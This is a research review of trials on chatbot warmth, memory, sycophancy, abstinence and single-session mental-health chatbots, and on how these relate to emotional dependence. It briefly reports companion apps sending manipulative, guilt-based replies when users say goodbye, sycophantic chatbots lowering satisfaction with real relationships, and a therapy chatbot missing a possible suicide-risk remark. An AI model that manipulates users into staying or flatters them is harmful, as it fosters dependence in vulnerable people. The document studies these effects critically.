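Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. This measure of separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, or nearly 6 points between the first Friday and the last, although every session was short. The rise was steeper with warmer chatbots, at an estimated rate of about 2.5 points a week at the warmest setting and 1.3 at the coldest, so distress increased even when the chatbot was designed to be distant.

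Most of the increase came in the final week, however, when people were about to lose daily access. That looks more like sadness at saying goodbye than a bond growing steadily by two points a week, so the figure can't reliably be projected over a year. Separation distress rose even with ten-minute sessions, but no group had longer ones, and hour-long sessions might have raised it much further.

The evidence on warmth is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random. Averaged over the month, separation distress was 6.04 points higher with the warm chatbots (λ above 0) than with the cold ones (λ below 0), a difference about as large as the total rise over the four weeks. A design that caps sessions at ten minutes but doesn't limit the chatbot's warmth therefore leaves in place a factor that increases separation distress.

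Attachment peaked at a warmth setting (λ) of 0.5 and was lower at 1, where people also found the chatbot less appealing. Kirk and colleagues suggest that very effusive behaviour puts people off because it exceeds what they expect of a machine. If so, making a very effusive chatbot slightly less warm could increase attachment, and a designer would have to lower the warmth well below 0.5 to reduce it. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They found that ordinary assistants were already on the warm side and getting warmer, with the typical 2025 model about as warm as their own chatbot at a λ of 0.28.

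Topic and warmth had different effects. The table shows how much each raised the average score over the month or at its end.

| Outcome, from 0 to 100 | Warm chatbot instead of cold | Personal topics instead of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
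| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Part of the 8.61-point effect of personal topics on reliance may come from how reliance was measured. The score combines wishing to talk to the chatbot between sessions with having used its information or acted on its advice that week, and it is easier to act on advice about insomnia than on a debate about rail policy. But the effect also grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which a fixed difference between the topics wouldn't explain. Although people came to rely more on the personal conversations, they rated them 4.3 points less helpful than the policy debates.

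Kirk and colleagues do not list separation distress among the effects of personal topics. This fits the OpenAI–MIT results, where a month of personal topics made people more willing to confide in AI but did not make them more dependent on it. Subject matter may mainly affect what people turn to a chatbot for, while warmth may have more effect on whether they miss it. Only two trials with different questionnaires support this interpretation, but it would explain why topic limits look effective in some results and useless in others.

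After four weeks, the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who discussed personal topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy. Warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

### Switching off the memory

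These results give little support to Shi and colleagues' proposal to cap a chatbot's memory. Memory had no detectable effect on how much people liked the chatbot, and its effects on attachment were mostly null. Participants did notice the memory. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose chatbot had memory gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose chatbot did not. Memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points, which was about a fifth of the effect of warmth.

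One possible reason is that warmth creates an impression of being known. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm one rated it 13 points higher for seeming to remember them. Four weeks of ten-minute conversations may also produce little worth remembering, especially when half of them concern government policy. A companion character that can bring up a complaint from months earlier has more to draw on, and nobody has tested a memory cap over that length of time.

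A second trial supports the same conclusion. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day, and it retained nothing between conversations. People with the sycophantic and neutral chatbots still felt more understood over time, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one.

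The sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. Their inclination to seek personal advice from the chatbot came closer to their inclination to ask friends and family. A schedule of one conversation every two days, with no memory, didn't prevent these differences, which came from how readily the chatbot agreed.

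The two trials conflict on how understood people felt. Kirk and colleagues found that this feeling declined by 1.7 points a week, and that it declined faster with warm chatbots. The trials used different chatbots and schedules. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked after each conversation, while Kirk and colleagues asked once a week, and a person might feel understood right after a conversation but be less sure of it a few days later.

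### Wanting the chatbot more and liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less every year and still crave them just as much.

Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this split. In the first session, people rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people tired of the warm chatbots and grew to like the cold ones. Meanwhile, separation distress rose, and faster with the warm chatbots. A company that chooses a chatbot version by asking users which reply they prefer in a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy the warm version a month later.

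The researchers estimated whether each person's liking (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and wanting (their separation distress) rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting went up | Wanting went down |
|---|---|---|
| Liking went up | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking went down | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues say that the 23.0% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed signals of dependency formation. This classification is based on the direction of each change, not its size, so it doesn't show that nearly a quarter of people became dependent. Someone whose separation distress rose from 5 to 8 while their liking fell from 80 to 78 would count. Since distress rose for most people in the final week, anyone who liked the chatbot even slightly less was likely to be in this group. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more useful, because the same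 loose definition applied to all of them.

Kirk and colleagues express that comparison as a number needed to harm, which is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to show the harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

There was one additional person who showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, and also for every 23 who discussed personal topics rather than policy. When people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot were compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one, there was one additional case for every 11. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.70, this implies that about 27% of the first group showed the pattern, against about 18% of the second.

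Among 11 people who discuss their personal lives with a warm chatbot for a month, about three will show the dependency pattern, compared with about two among 11 similar people who debate policy with a cold one. The additional harm is about one case per 11 people. This does not mean that one user in 11 becomes dependent, because two of the three would have shown the pattern anyway and the pattern is much milder than dependence.

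The result for the combination is fairly reliable (p = 0.002), but the result for warmth alone is less so. Its p value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only evidence of harm. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

### One conversation compared with a month

At the end of both trials, the researchers told participants that the chatbot's servers would be shut down and that they could say goodbye to it or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. After a month of conversations, 44% chose to say goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left immediately. This is some evidence that the weekly question measured something real.

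The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one conversation (95% confidence interval 1.74 to 2.33). Kirk and colleagues describe this as twice as likely, which slightly overstates the difference because odds differ from probabilities. After a month, 44% said goodbye, which implies that roughly 28% did after one conversation, so goodbyes were about 1.6 times as common after a month. Many of those 28% were presumably being polite. Warmth detectably affected goodbyes after a month but not after one conversation.

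A single conversation also had no detectable effect of warmth on people's interest in AI companionship. Four weeks later, those who had talked with a warm chatbot scored 1.3 points higher than those who had talked with a cold one, a difference well within chance. After a month of conversations, the difference was 5.8 points. For personal topics, the contrast between one conversation and a month of them is less clear, with differences of 2.7 points (p = 0.08) and 7.5 points respectively.

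Comparing the two trials does not establish that limiting the number of conversations prevents the effect, because people were not randomised between them. Both groups came from the same recruitment pool, but they may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how willing they were to spend a month talking to a chatbot. People in the month-long trial also answered on the last day, straight after their final conversation, whereas the others answered after four weeks without any contact. Some of the extra interest in companionship might have faded if the month-long group had waited as long.

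A single conversation can have a short-term effect. In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that, compared with a neutral chatbot, one discussion with a sycophantic chatbot made people expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them, and feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, and the researchers measured them immediately after the discussion. The effects may disappear within a day if nothing renews them, in which case the gaps between conversations would matter as much as the number. No trial has compared, say, 20 conversations in one month with 20 spread over a year.

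### What people did when a fixed course ended

If short daily chatbot sessions create a habit, people should continue them after they stop being paid to. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested this in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to talk with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks.

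Four weeks after the course ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Fourteen of the Replika users (22%) had continued after the course, and six were still using it at the time of the survey. Of the word-game players, 40 (62%) had continued and 26 were still playing. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health during the trial.

This is good evidence against the idea that any regular contact with a companion app makes people dependent. It is weaker evidence about the minority who do become dependent, since a group of 65 might contain only two or three of them, and the six who carried on with Replika could include people with a problem. The word games also complicate the case for rationing. Wordle, one of the three games, is strictly bounded, with a single new puzzle a day, yet people came back to it far more than to a chatbot that would talk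 for as long as they liked. A daily limit doesn't stop a habit from forming and may even encourage it, although returning to a puzzle isn't dependence.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues. The researchers encouraged 89 people to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as usual. Attachment to the chatbot increased among the 89, but dependency did not. This is another reason not to treat the rising separation distress in Kirk and colleagues' trial as the start of dependence in most people.

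*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) that included a diary group, which the OpenAI–MIT trial lacked. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* later published the study. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a chatbot called Sam, texted another first-year student, or wrote a brief diary entry each day. Sam's instructions were to listen, validate feelings and check in, as a caring friend might.

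According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Sam's users felt less negative after their chats than the journal writers did after their entries, but only the students who texted another student were less lonely by the end of the fortnight. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that very few of Sam's users kept chatting with it afterwards, while a third of the students with human partners swapped contact details at the end.

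Petrova notes that the human pairs had an advantage because they met briefly in person before they began texting. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, and a campus offers plenty of company. The trial did not measure dependence or include a version of Sam without limits. It is relevant to bounded design because a short, supportive programme with a warm chatbot ended with little trouble, but it did not produce the benefit that two weeks of texting a fellow student did, an option that someone isolated at home might not have.

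### Caps, endings and abstinence

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to use the same chatbot with or without a usage cap, although researchers have tested such limits on phones and games. No one seems to have compared a planned ending with an abrupt one either.

The closest evidence on ending conversations concerns chatbots that discourage users from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' farewells with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. These messages increased engagement, so banning them might shorten conversations without a timer. It is unknown whether a ban would also reduce dependence.

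Kirk and colleagues let participants decide whether to say goodbye to the chatbot, and those who did were already more attached, so the study fell just short of testing planned endings. If the researchers had randomly assigned half the participants to a goodbye and half to none, they could have compared how the two groups felt a week later. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings, so a brusque goodbye may be worse than none.

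At least one controlled trial has tested abstinence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from any device. Earlier evidence on abstinence was thin. For example, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed 11 South Korean workers who gave up language models for four days, with no comparison group.

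Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a small difference, about enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported than the one-day group. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state or general wellbeing, or noticeably in how much they worked.

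Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness persisted, at 0.16 standard deviations. People in the two-week group also said they were using AI less than the others were. The ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference in use, but they also showed no surge. If rationing a chatbot makes people crave it, a surge should have appeared at this point. The two-week group also felt more competent and autonomous by then, although they hadn't at the end of the break. That is roughly what one would expect if time away gives people practice at managing alone, but the questions were about life in general, not about coping with distress.

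The effect on problematic use was not statistically significant (−0.12 standard deviations, p = 0.079). The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues did not report a measure of emotional dependence, so the trial can't show whether people came to need the chatbot less.

For 84.4% of participants, productivity was the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. If those small exchanges explain the drop in loneliness, a rule that confined ChatGPT to practical tasks would not have produced it. People who had held their accounts for longer benefited more from the break, but people who used AI for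 more hours a day did not, which weakens the case for a daily time cap.

Everyone in the trial knew which group they were in, and people who expected a break from technology to do them good may have reported that it did. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, while the one-day group could earn $5.71. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for the difference in dropout and got similar results. Of the two-week participants who finished, 81% complied fully. The real figure may be lower, because the researchers could see ChatGPT messages sent from a phone but relied on participants' own reports for other chatbots.

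Zhao and colleagues do not recommend abstinence as a remedy, because people would lose too much that is useful. Their results also can't be scaled down to estimate the effect of a 30-minute daily limit, because someone with no access has to ask a colleague, while someone with half an hour can save it for whatever she would least like to ask a person. The trial admitted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who would be heartbroken to lose a chatbot.

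## Trials of single-session interventions

A single-session intervention is a structured programme designed to help in one sitting, with no further visit assumed. This is about the strictest possible limit on the number of conversations, and researchers have tested the format in hundreds of trials, mostly without a chatbot. Northwestern University's *Single session interventions significantly reduce mental health issues for youth and adults* (2025) explains that the format allows for the many patients who may not return for a follow-up appointment. One is the most common number of therapy sessions that people attend, according to The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research. Researchers developed the format for people who might leave treatment too early, not to prevent attachment or the prolonged use that causes concern about chatbots.

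### One idea, an exercise and a plan

The psychologist Jessica Schleider and her colleagues built the Action Brings Change Project, an online programme for adolescents with low mood. It takes 20 to 30 minutes and involves no therapist or chatbot. It opens with the idea that doing things you value can lift your mood, and explains how behaviour affects feelings. Users then do an exercise in which they pick out the parts of life that give them enjoyment and meaning, or once did, such as family, friends, school or hobbies.

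They then make a plan by choosing three activities from a list and adapting them to their own lives. For each, they write down what they might gain from it, what could get in the way and how they would deal with that. A 15-year-old who has stopped seeing her friends might plan to walk home with one of them on Thursday. She writes that it would be nice to laugh about something, that she will be tempted to claim she has homework, and that she will text her friend the night before so it's harder to back out. The programme ends there, and nothing in the plan requires her to return to the programme.

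Project Personality, another of Schleider's programmes, teaches that personal traits can change. Users end the session by writing to a younger student to explain why, which puts them in the position of giving help instead of receiving it. Companion characters rarely put users in that position, unless the character itself is supposed to need help.

### What the pooled trials found

The broadest summary of the evidence is *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement* (Schleider, Zapata and colleagues, 2025), an umbrella review of 24 systematic reviews covering 415 trials. Participants were aged five to 90. Twenty of the 24 reviews reported a benefit on at least one outcome, which is a lenient standard because most reviews examined several. The Mental Elf breaks the results down by problem.

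| Problem | Reviews that found an overall benefit |
|---|---|
| Substance use | 8 of 10 |
| Anxiety | 8 of 9 |
| Depression | 5 of 6 |
| Eating problems | 1 of 2 |

Twelve of the reviews pooled their results statistically. Researchers usually express such results as a standardised effect size:

effect size = (average in the programme group − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The overall effect of a single session was −0.25. On symptom scores, a negative number means the programme group ended up with fewer symptoms. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had a session ended up better off than about 60% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. Similar umbrella reviews of therapy over several sessions found an effect of −0.34, or about 63%. Of four meta-analyses that compared the two formats directly, two found no significant difference, one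 favoured a single session and one favoured several.

These figures mostly describe conversations with a trained person. Sixteen of the reviews covered sessions delivered by people, and four covered self-guided programmes for young people. Some reviews also included trials without random assignment, and many did not report registering their plans in advance. Follow-up ranged from a few minutes to two years, so the pooled effect can't show how long the benefit lasts. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, a 2026 review, rated four of its seven reviews of single-session interventions high in quality, two moderate and one low.

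Self-guided programmes are closer to a bounded chatbot, and their effects are smaller. *Self‐administered single‐session interventions for mental health in young people* (Ball, Meiser‐Stedman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 randomised trials with 5,628 participants aged 8 to 25. The pooled effect was −0.24 for anxiety and −0.11 for depression. The prediction interval for depression, the range where the effect in a new trial would probably fall, ran from −0.42 to 0.19, so a new programme might help noticeably, do nothing or leave people slightly worse off than the comparison group.

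About a quarter of the trials had a high risk of bias, mainly because participants dropped out and researchers handled the missing data poorly. Ball and colleagues also used the earliest measurement after each session, often taken the same day, so their averages provide little evidence of how long the effects last. They note that some effects have lasted nine months.

Session length made no detectable difference in their analysis. *Longer single session interventions may not be better* (Kaveladze et al., 2025) draws a similar conclusion from two randomised trials. This is encouraging for time caps, because it suggests that a structured programme can be short without losing much of its benefit. It does not show that an unstructured conversation would be just as useful if a timer cut it off.

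### Twelve programmes and a lesson about trout

The largest recent test is *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression* (2026). A megastudy tests many interventions at once against the same comparison group. The researchers invited anyone to submit a ten-minute programme, received 66 submissions, and selected 11. They added an adult version of the Action Brings Change Project, which had worked for adolescents but had not reduced depression in adults.

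One trial randomly assigned 7,505 American adults to one of 12 single-session programmes or to a ten-minute lesson about trout, with a video, a reading passage and a writing exercise. The trout lesson took as much attention as the programmes but had nothing to do with mental health. To take part, people had to score at least 10 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. Their average score was 15.4, which counts as moderately severe.

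Straight after the session, 11 of the 12 programmes had raised people's sense of agency (their belief that they can find ways around their problems) more than the trout lesson had. Four weeks later, when 78% of participants answered a follow-up survey, only two programmes had reduced depression significantly more than the lesson, and neither result remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The more effective of the two, an interactive text exercise in reframing a negative thought, had an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. The average effect of all 12 programmes was 0.07 standard deviations.

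Depression scores fell by 2.99 points over four weeks in the group that spent ten minutes learning about trout. The researchers had recruited people when they were feeling bad, and 60% had recently had some form of mental health support, so many would probably have improved anyway. People who did the best programme improved by 0.76 points more, which is less than one step on one question of the questionnaire, which has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3. About four-fifths of their total improvement would have happened if they had learned about trout instead. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the person who had done the programme would have improved more about 54 times in 100.

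An effect this small could still be worthwhile for a free ten-minute programme that reaches millions of people, but it would be hard for any one of them to notice. The adult version of the Action Brings Change Project reduced depression by 0.43 points more than the trout lesson, a difference that could be due to chance. A programme in which people described a negative thought and a language model wrote a story about someone overcoming it also reduced depression more than the trout lesson, by 0.24 points.

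### Three chatbots built for one session

A chatbot can ask about a person's own situation, which a fixed programme can do only crudely. Researchers have tested at least three chatbots designed for a single session. In each trial, people improved after using the chatbot. But people with problems often improve by themselves, as the trout group did, so the chatbot's effect has to be judged by whether its users improved more than the comparison group.

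*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned people with a relationship problem to one of two tasks. In the final sample, 130 people talked with Amanda, a version of GPT-4o instructed to act as a relationship therapist, and 128 completed a writing exercise. The writing group described a recent disagreement, considered how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone would see it, and planned how to take that view over the next two weeks.

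Both groups improved on 13 of 14 outcomes, including relationship satisfaction and wellbeing. On almost all of them, the groups did not differ significantly. Amanda's users were less likely to report withdrawing when their partner raised a problem, but this difference had disappeared two weeks later. The writers were less distressed about their relationship problem overall, but they had been so before they started.

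The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show that either task caused the improvement. It also doesn't prove that the two were equally effective, since a trial of this size could miss a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, the typical effect of a single session. The analysis left out people who abandoned the conversation, which may have made Amanda look more effective than it was.

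In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested a rule-based chatbot, ED ESSI, with 60 people waiting for eating disorder treatment in Australia. ED ESSI can give only replies that its designers wrote in advance, which health professionals and people with experience of eating disorders had considered the safest approach. Thirty participants had a 30-minute session with the chatbot about starvation, the cycle of dieting and regular eating. The other 30 received information sheets on the same topics, which took about as long to read.

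Here the groups did differ. After three months, eating disorder symptoms had fallen by 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 6 among chatbot users and by 0.3 among readers. Chatbot users also improved more on anxiety and on how far the disorder disrupted their lives. However, everyone knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. Most people had also begun treatment by three months, and more had in the chatbot group. The one-month result is easier to interpret because about half of each group had started treatment by then. At that point, symptoms had fallen by 0.5 points among chatbot users and 0.1 among readers.

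The trial does not show that the ED ESSI chatbot reduced depression more than the information sheets did. Depression scores fell by 3.6 points among chatbot users and by 1.5 points among those who read the sheets, but the difference between these changes was not statistically significant (p = 0.251). The paper's abstract lists depression among the outcomes on which ED ESSI did better, but the p value it gives (p = 0.002) comes from comparing chatbot users with their own earlier scores, not with the readers.

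*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports a test of an app called *overit* with 254 adults. The app uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to lead people through four phases. They tell the story of the breakup, identify a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", consider other explanations, and put into words what has changed. After each message, one request to the model produces the reply and another checks the person's progress. Menzel and colleagues separated these jobs because a model told both to comfort and to challenge people tends only to comfort them. The session ends within 18 turns, and the app instructs the model to say a warm, definitive goodbye.

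A week later, breakup distress had fallen by 9.2 points among people who used *overit* and by 3.7 among people who had only filled in surveys. The effect size was −0.70, nearly three times the average for single-session interventions. After about a month it was −0.26, because the survey group had largely caught up. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. A third of participants were missing at the one-week follow-up. The average breakup had happened almost 18 months earlier, so the trial provides little evidence about the chatbot's effect in the first two weeks after a breakup.

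| Trial and outcome | Average fall with the chatbot | Average fall in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Amanda: distress about the problem, 2 weeks | 0.72 | 0.68 (writing exercise) |
| ED ESSI: eating disorder symptoms, 3 months | 0.9 | 0.3 (information sheets) |
| *overit*: breakup distress, 1 week | 9.2 | 3.7 (surveys only) |
| *overit*: breakup distress, about 1 month | 9.8 | 7.3 (surveys only) |

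The scales differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The comparison groups also differ, which may explain much of the contrast between Amanda and *overit*. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, warn that an unengaging comparison can inflate a chatbot's apparent benefit, while one with helpful ingredients can hide a real one. Amanda was compared with an exercise that earlier research had found useful, whereas *overit* was compared with a questionnaire. The benefit of *overit* might have looked much smaller against 20 minutes of writing.

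If a writing exercise helps as much as a chatbot, it has an advantage as a safeguard against emotional dependence, because people are unlikely to grow attached to four writing prompts. However, some people who would never start the writing might talk to a chatbot.

The three chatbots also had very different limits. *overit* had a maximum number of turns, and ED ESSI followed a script. Amanda's instructions set a minimum of 20 exchanges and no maximum, and conversations ranged from 7 to 83. None of the trials compared a chatbot with an unlimited version of itself, so the limits may not have contributed to the results even where the chatbot did better.

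### Whether anyone became dependent

None of the three chatbot trials reported a measure of emotional dependence, problematic use or separation distress. They also did not report whether participants returned to the chatbot or used other chatbots more afterwards. Vowels and colleagues asked participants how willing they were to use AI devices, which does not measure actual use, and analysed the answers in a separate paper. Sharp and colleagues checked log-in records to confirm that people had used ED ESSI, so they may already have the data to count return visits. The megastudy did not measure dependence either.

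These trials show that a brief format can help some people, but they don't show that it prevents dependence. A programme could relieve distress yet leave its users more inclined to seek out chatbots, or it could fail to improve their mood without making them more dependent.

Chatbots that relieve distress similarly can differ in how much they encourage reliance, even within a few minutes. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* compared two warm chatbots in a three-turn experiment. One helped people work out how to handle their feelings themselves, and the other offered reassurance based on its relationship with them. Both reduced negative feelings by more than 1.6 points, with no significant difference between them. But people who received the relational reassurance felt more need for AI and more strongly intended to rely on it. Those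 who had practised handling their feelings were more confident in their own abilities and recovered better during a task without AI.

The two chatbots did equally well on mood but differed in how much reliance they produced. The sessions were equally short, so their length can't explain this difference. The reliance measures covered only immediate beliefs and intentions, but they suggest that a single session is safer if it teaches a skill than if it offers a bond.

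Most single-session programmes teach a skill, which is the best indirect reason to expect them to cause little dependence. Four weeks after the megastudy's sessions, people in six of the 12 programmes still had a greater sense of agency than the trout group, although the differences were small (0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations). Someone who feels able to solve her own problems may have less use for Theo. But people can feel capable and still miss a chatbot, so measuring agency can't replace measuring dependence.

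Adding a dependence questionnaire to trials like these would not show whether a one-session limit prevents dependence. Few people are likely to become dependent after one conversation with any chatbot, as the weak effects of a single conversation in Kirk and colleagues' trials suggest, so scores would probably be low with or without a limit. A useful trial would compare people offered one session with people offered the same chatbot without limits, and follow both groups for months.

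Such a trial would also have to be large. Suppose 2% of people with unlimited access became dependent within a year, and a one-session limit halved that rate. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A group the size of Amanda's would contain two or three dependent people without the limit and one or two with it.

The researchers would need to track switching to other chatbots as well, since 72% of Amanda's participants had already used one.

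### Who takes part, and who needs more

The participants in these trials were not typical of the people safeguards are meant to protect. The megastudy recruited from websites that pay people to complete surveys, and many participants were probably not looking for help. Vowels and colleagues excluded people who reported suicidal thoughts, domestic violence or frequent emotional abuse. Sharp and colleagues excluded people at high medical or psychiatric risk, and everyone in their trial was already waiting to see a psychologist. *overit* was available only on iPhones. None of the chatbot trials selected people who were lonely or already attached to a companion app, so the results provide very little evidence about whether such people would accept a single session or stop after one.

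The exclusions were sensible because a chatbot may fail to recognise a person in danger. The researchers found three possible safety concerns in Amanda's conversations, only one of which Amanda had explored. It did not follow up when a participant wrote of feeling like "just giving up". A strict ending could make this kind of failure worse if the conversation closes before anyone has noticed the problem.

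Many people also need more than one session. After three months, ED ESSI's users still had clinically significant impairment on average, and the recommended treatment for eating disorders takes 20 to 40 sessions. According to the megastudy, longer treatments for depression have an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.07 for its ten-minute programmes. Schleider and colleagues recommend single sessions to complement longer therapy, not replace it.

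Advocates reply that one session can be a first step. ED ESSI provides the best evidence. Within three months, 28 of its 30 users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the 30 people who received information sheets (p = 0.042). By then, everyone in both groups had been offered an appointment. All nine people in the comparison group who had not started treatment said they were worried about money, and four also doubted they could recover. If the result is replicated in a larger trial, it would be an excellent outcome for a bounded chatbot, because people went on to get help from a person.

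In the megastudy, however, people who had completed a programme felt slightly less ready to make changes four weeks later than people who had learned about trout. Those who completed a programme may have been disappointed when their early hope was not fulfilled. The trout group may also have been more eager because they had signed up to test a mental health resource and were still waiting for one. Both explanations are uncertain because the difference was tiny and the two-question measure was unreliable. Relative to the trout group, readiness dropped most after a programme that recommended further support, such as an app or a therapist, to match each person's needs. Recommending further support may not be enough to get people to seek it.

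*Same-Day Counseling* notes that most single-session counselling services let clients come back, and that returning clients may see a different counsellor because many services work in teams. Clients can therefore continue to get help without necessarily building a relationship with one person. A chatbot could imitate this by starting each session without any memory of the last, but the trials of chatbot memory so far give little reason to expect that this alone would prevent attachment.

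*Bridging the gap*, an Australian paper on single sessions for young people, points out that online programmes can also be repeated. Repetition might help people who need more support, but it removes the limit on the number of conversations. Someone who completes a 20-minute session every night has a nightly habit, even though each session ends. The trials described here tested only a single session.

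## How people use digital therapeutics, and when they stop

A typical digital therapeutic is designed to be used several times a week for a month or two, and then it ends. This gives users far more time to form a bond with the software than a single session does. Most people who download a mental health app stop using it long before any planned ending. Usage figures alone can't show whether stopping early protects them from dependence or just means that they go without treatment.

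### How a course is bounded

A multi-week programme usually divides its material into modules, each with one lesson and an exercise. The software may release them on a schedule so that users can't get through a month's work in a weekend. Check-ins, usually short questionnaires, track symptoms. Discharge comes after the last module. Software often just runs out of new material at this point, whereas in a clinic the therapist and patient would go over what has changed, plan for setbacks and agree on how the patient can return.

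Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, tested an unusually strict course in Hong Kong. They randomly assigned 285 adults to ten days with a chatbot or to a waiting list. A virtual assistant called Boon covered one topic a day, such as anger, stress or the difference between loneliness and solitude, in 10 to 15 minutes. People had to finish each topic on the day it arrived, because access expired the next day. After the course, they had one week to revisit completed topics.

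The course helped a little, but only briefly. After ten days, depression had fallen by about one point on the 27-point PHQ-9 in the chatbot group and had not changed in the waiting-list group. However, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. By the final survey (at one month according to the abstract, but day 21 according to the methods section), depression in the chatbot group was no longer significantly below its starting level. By then, 27% of the chatbot group had stopped answering surveys, compared with 9% of the waiting-list group. Those who stopped had been more depressed and anxious at the start than those who continued.

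### Scripted and generated conversations

Boon, like ED ESSI, is a rule-based chatbot, and its users choose their answers from a menu. Woebot, the best-known chatbot of this kind, taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Tong and colleagues cite a 2017 trial in which it reduced depressive symptoms more than an information-only alternative did, with an effect size of 0.44. They also note that users of rule-based chatbots often find them repetitive and boring.

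A scripted conversation ends when the script runs out, but a generative chatbot composes its replies with a language model and can always produce another. Designers who want the conversation to end have to build in an ending.

Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, had very few limits in its trial. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people with depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder had unlimited access for four weeks, with regular prompts to talk. The other 104 had no access. For the next four weeks, the Therabot group could still start conversations, but the prompts stopped.

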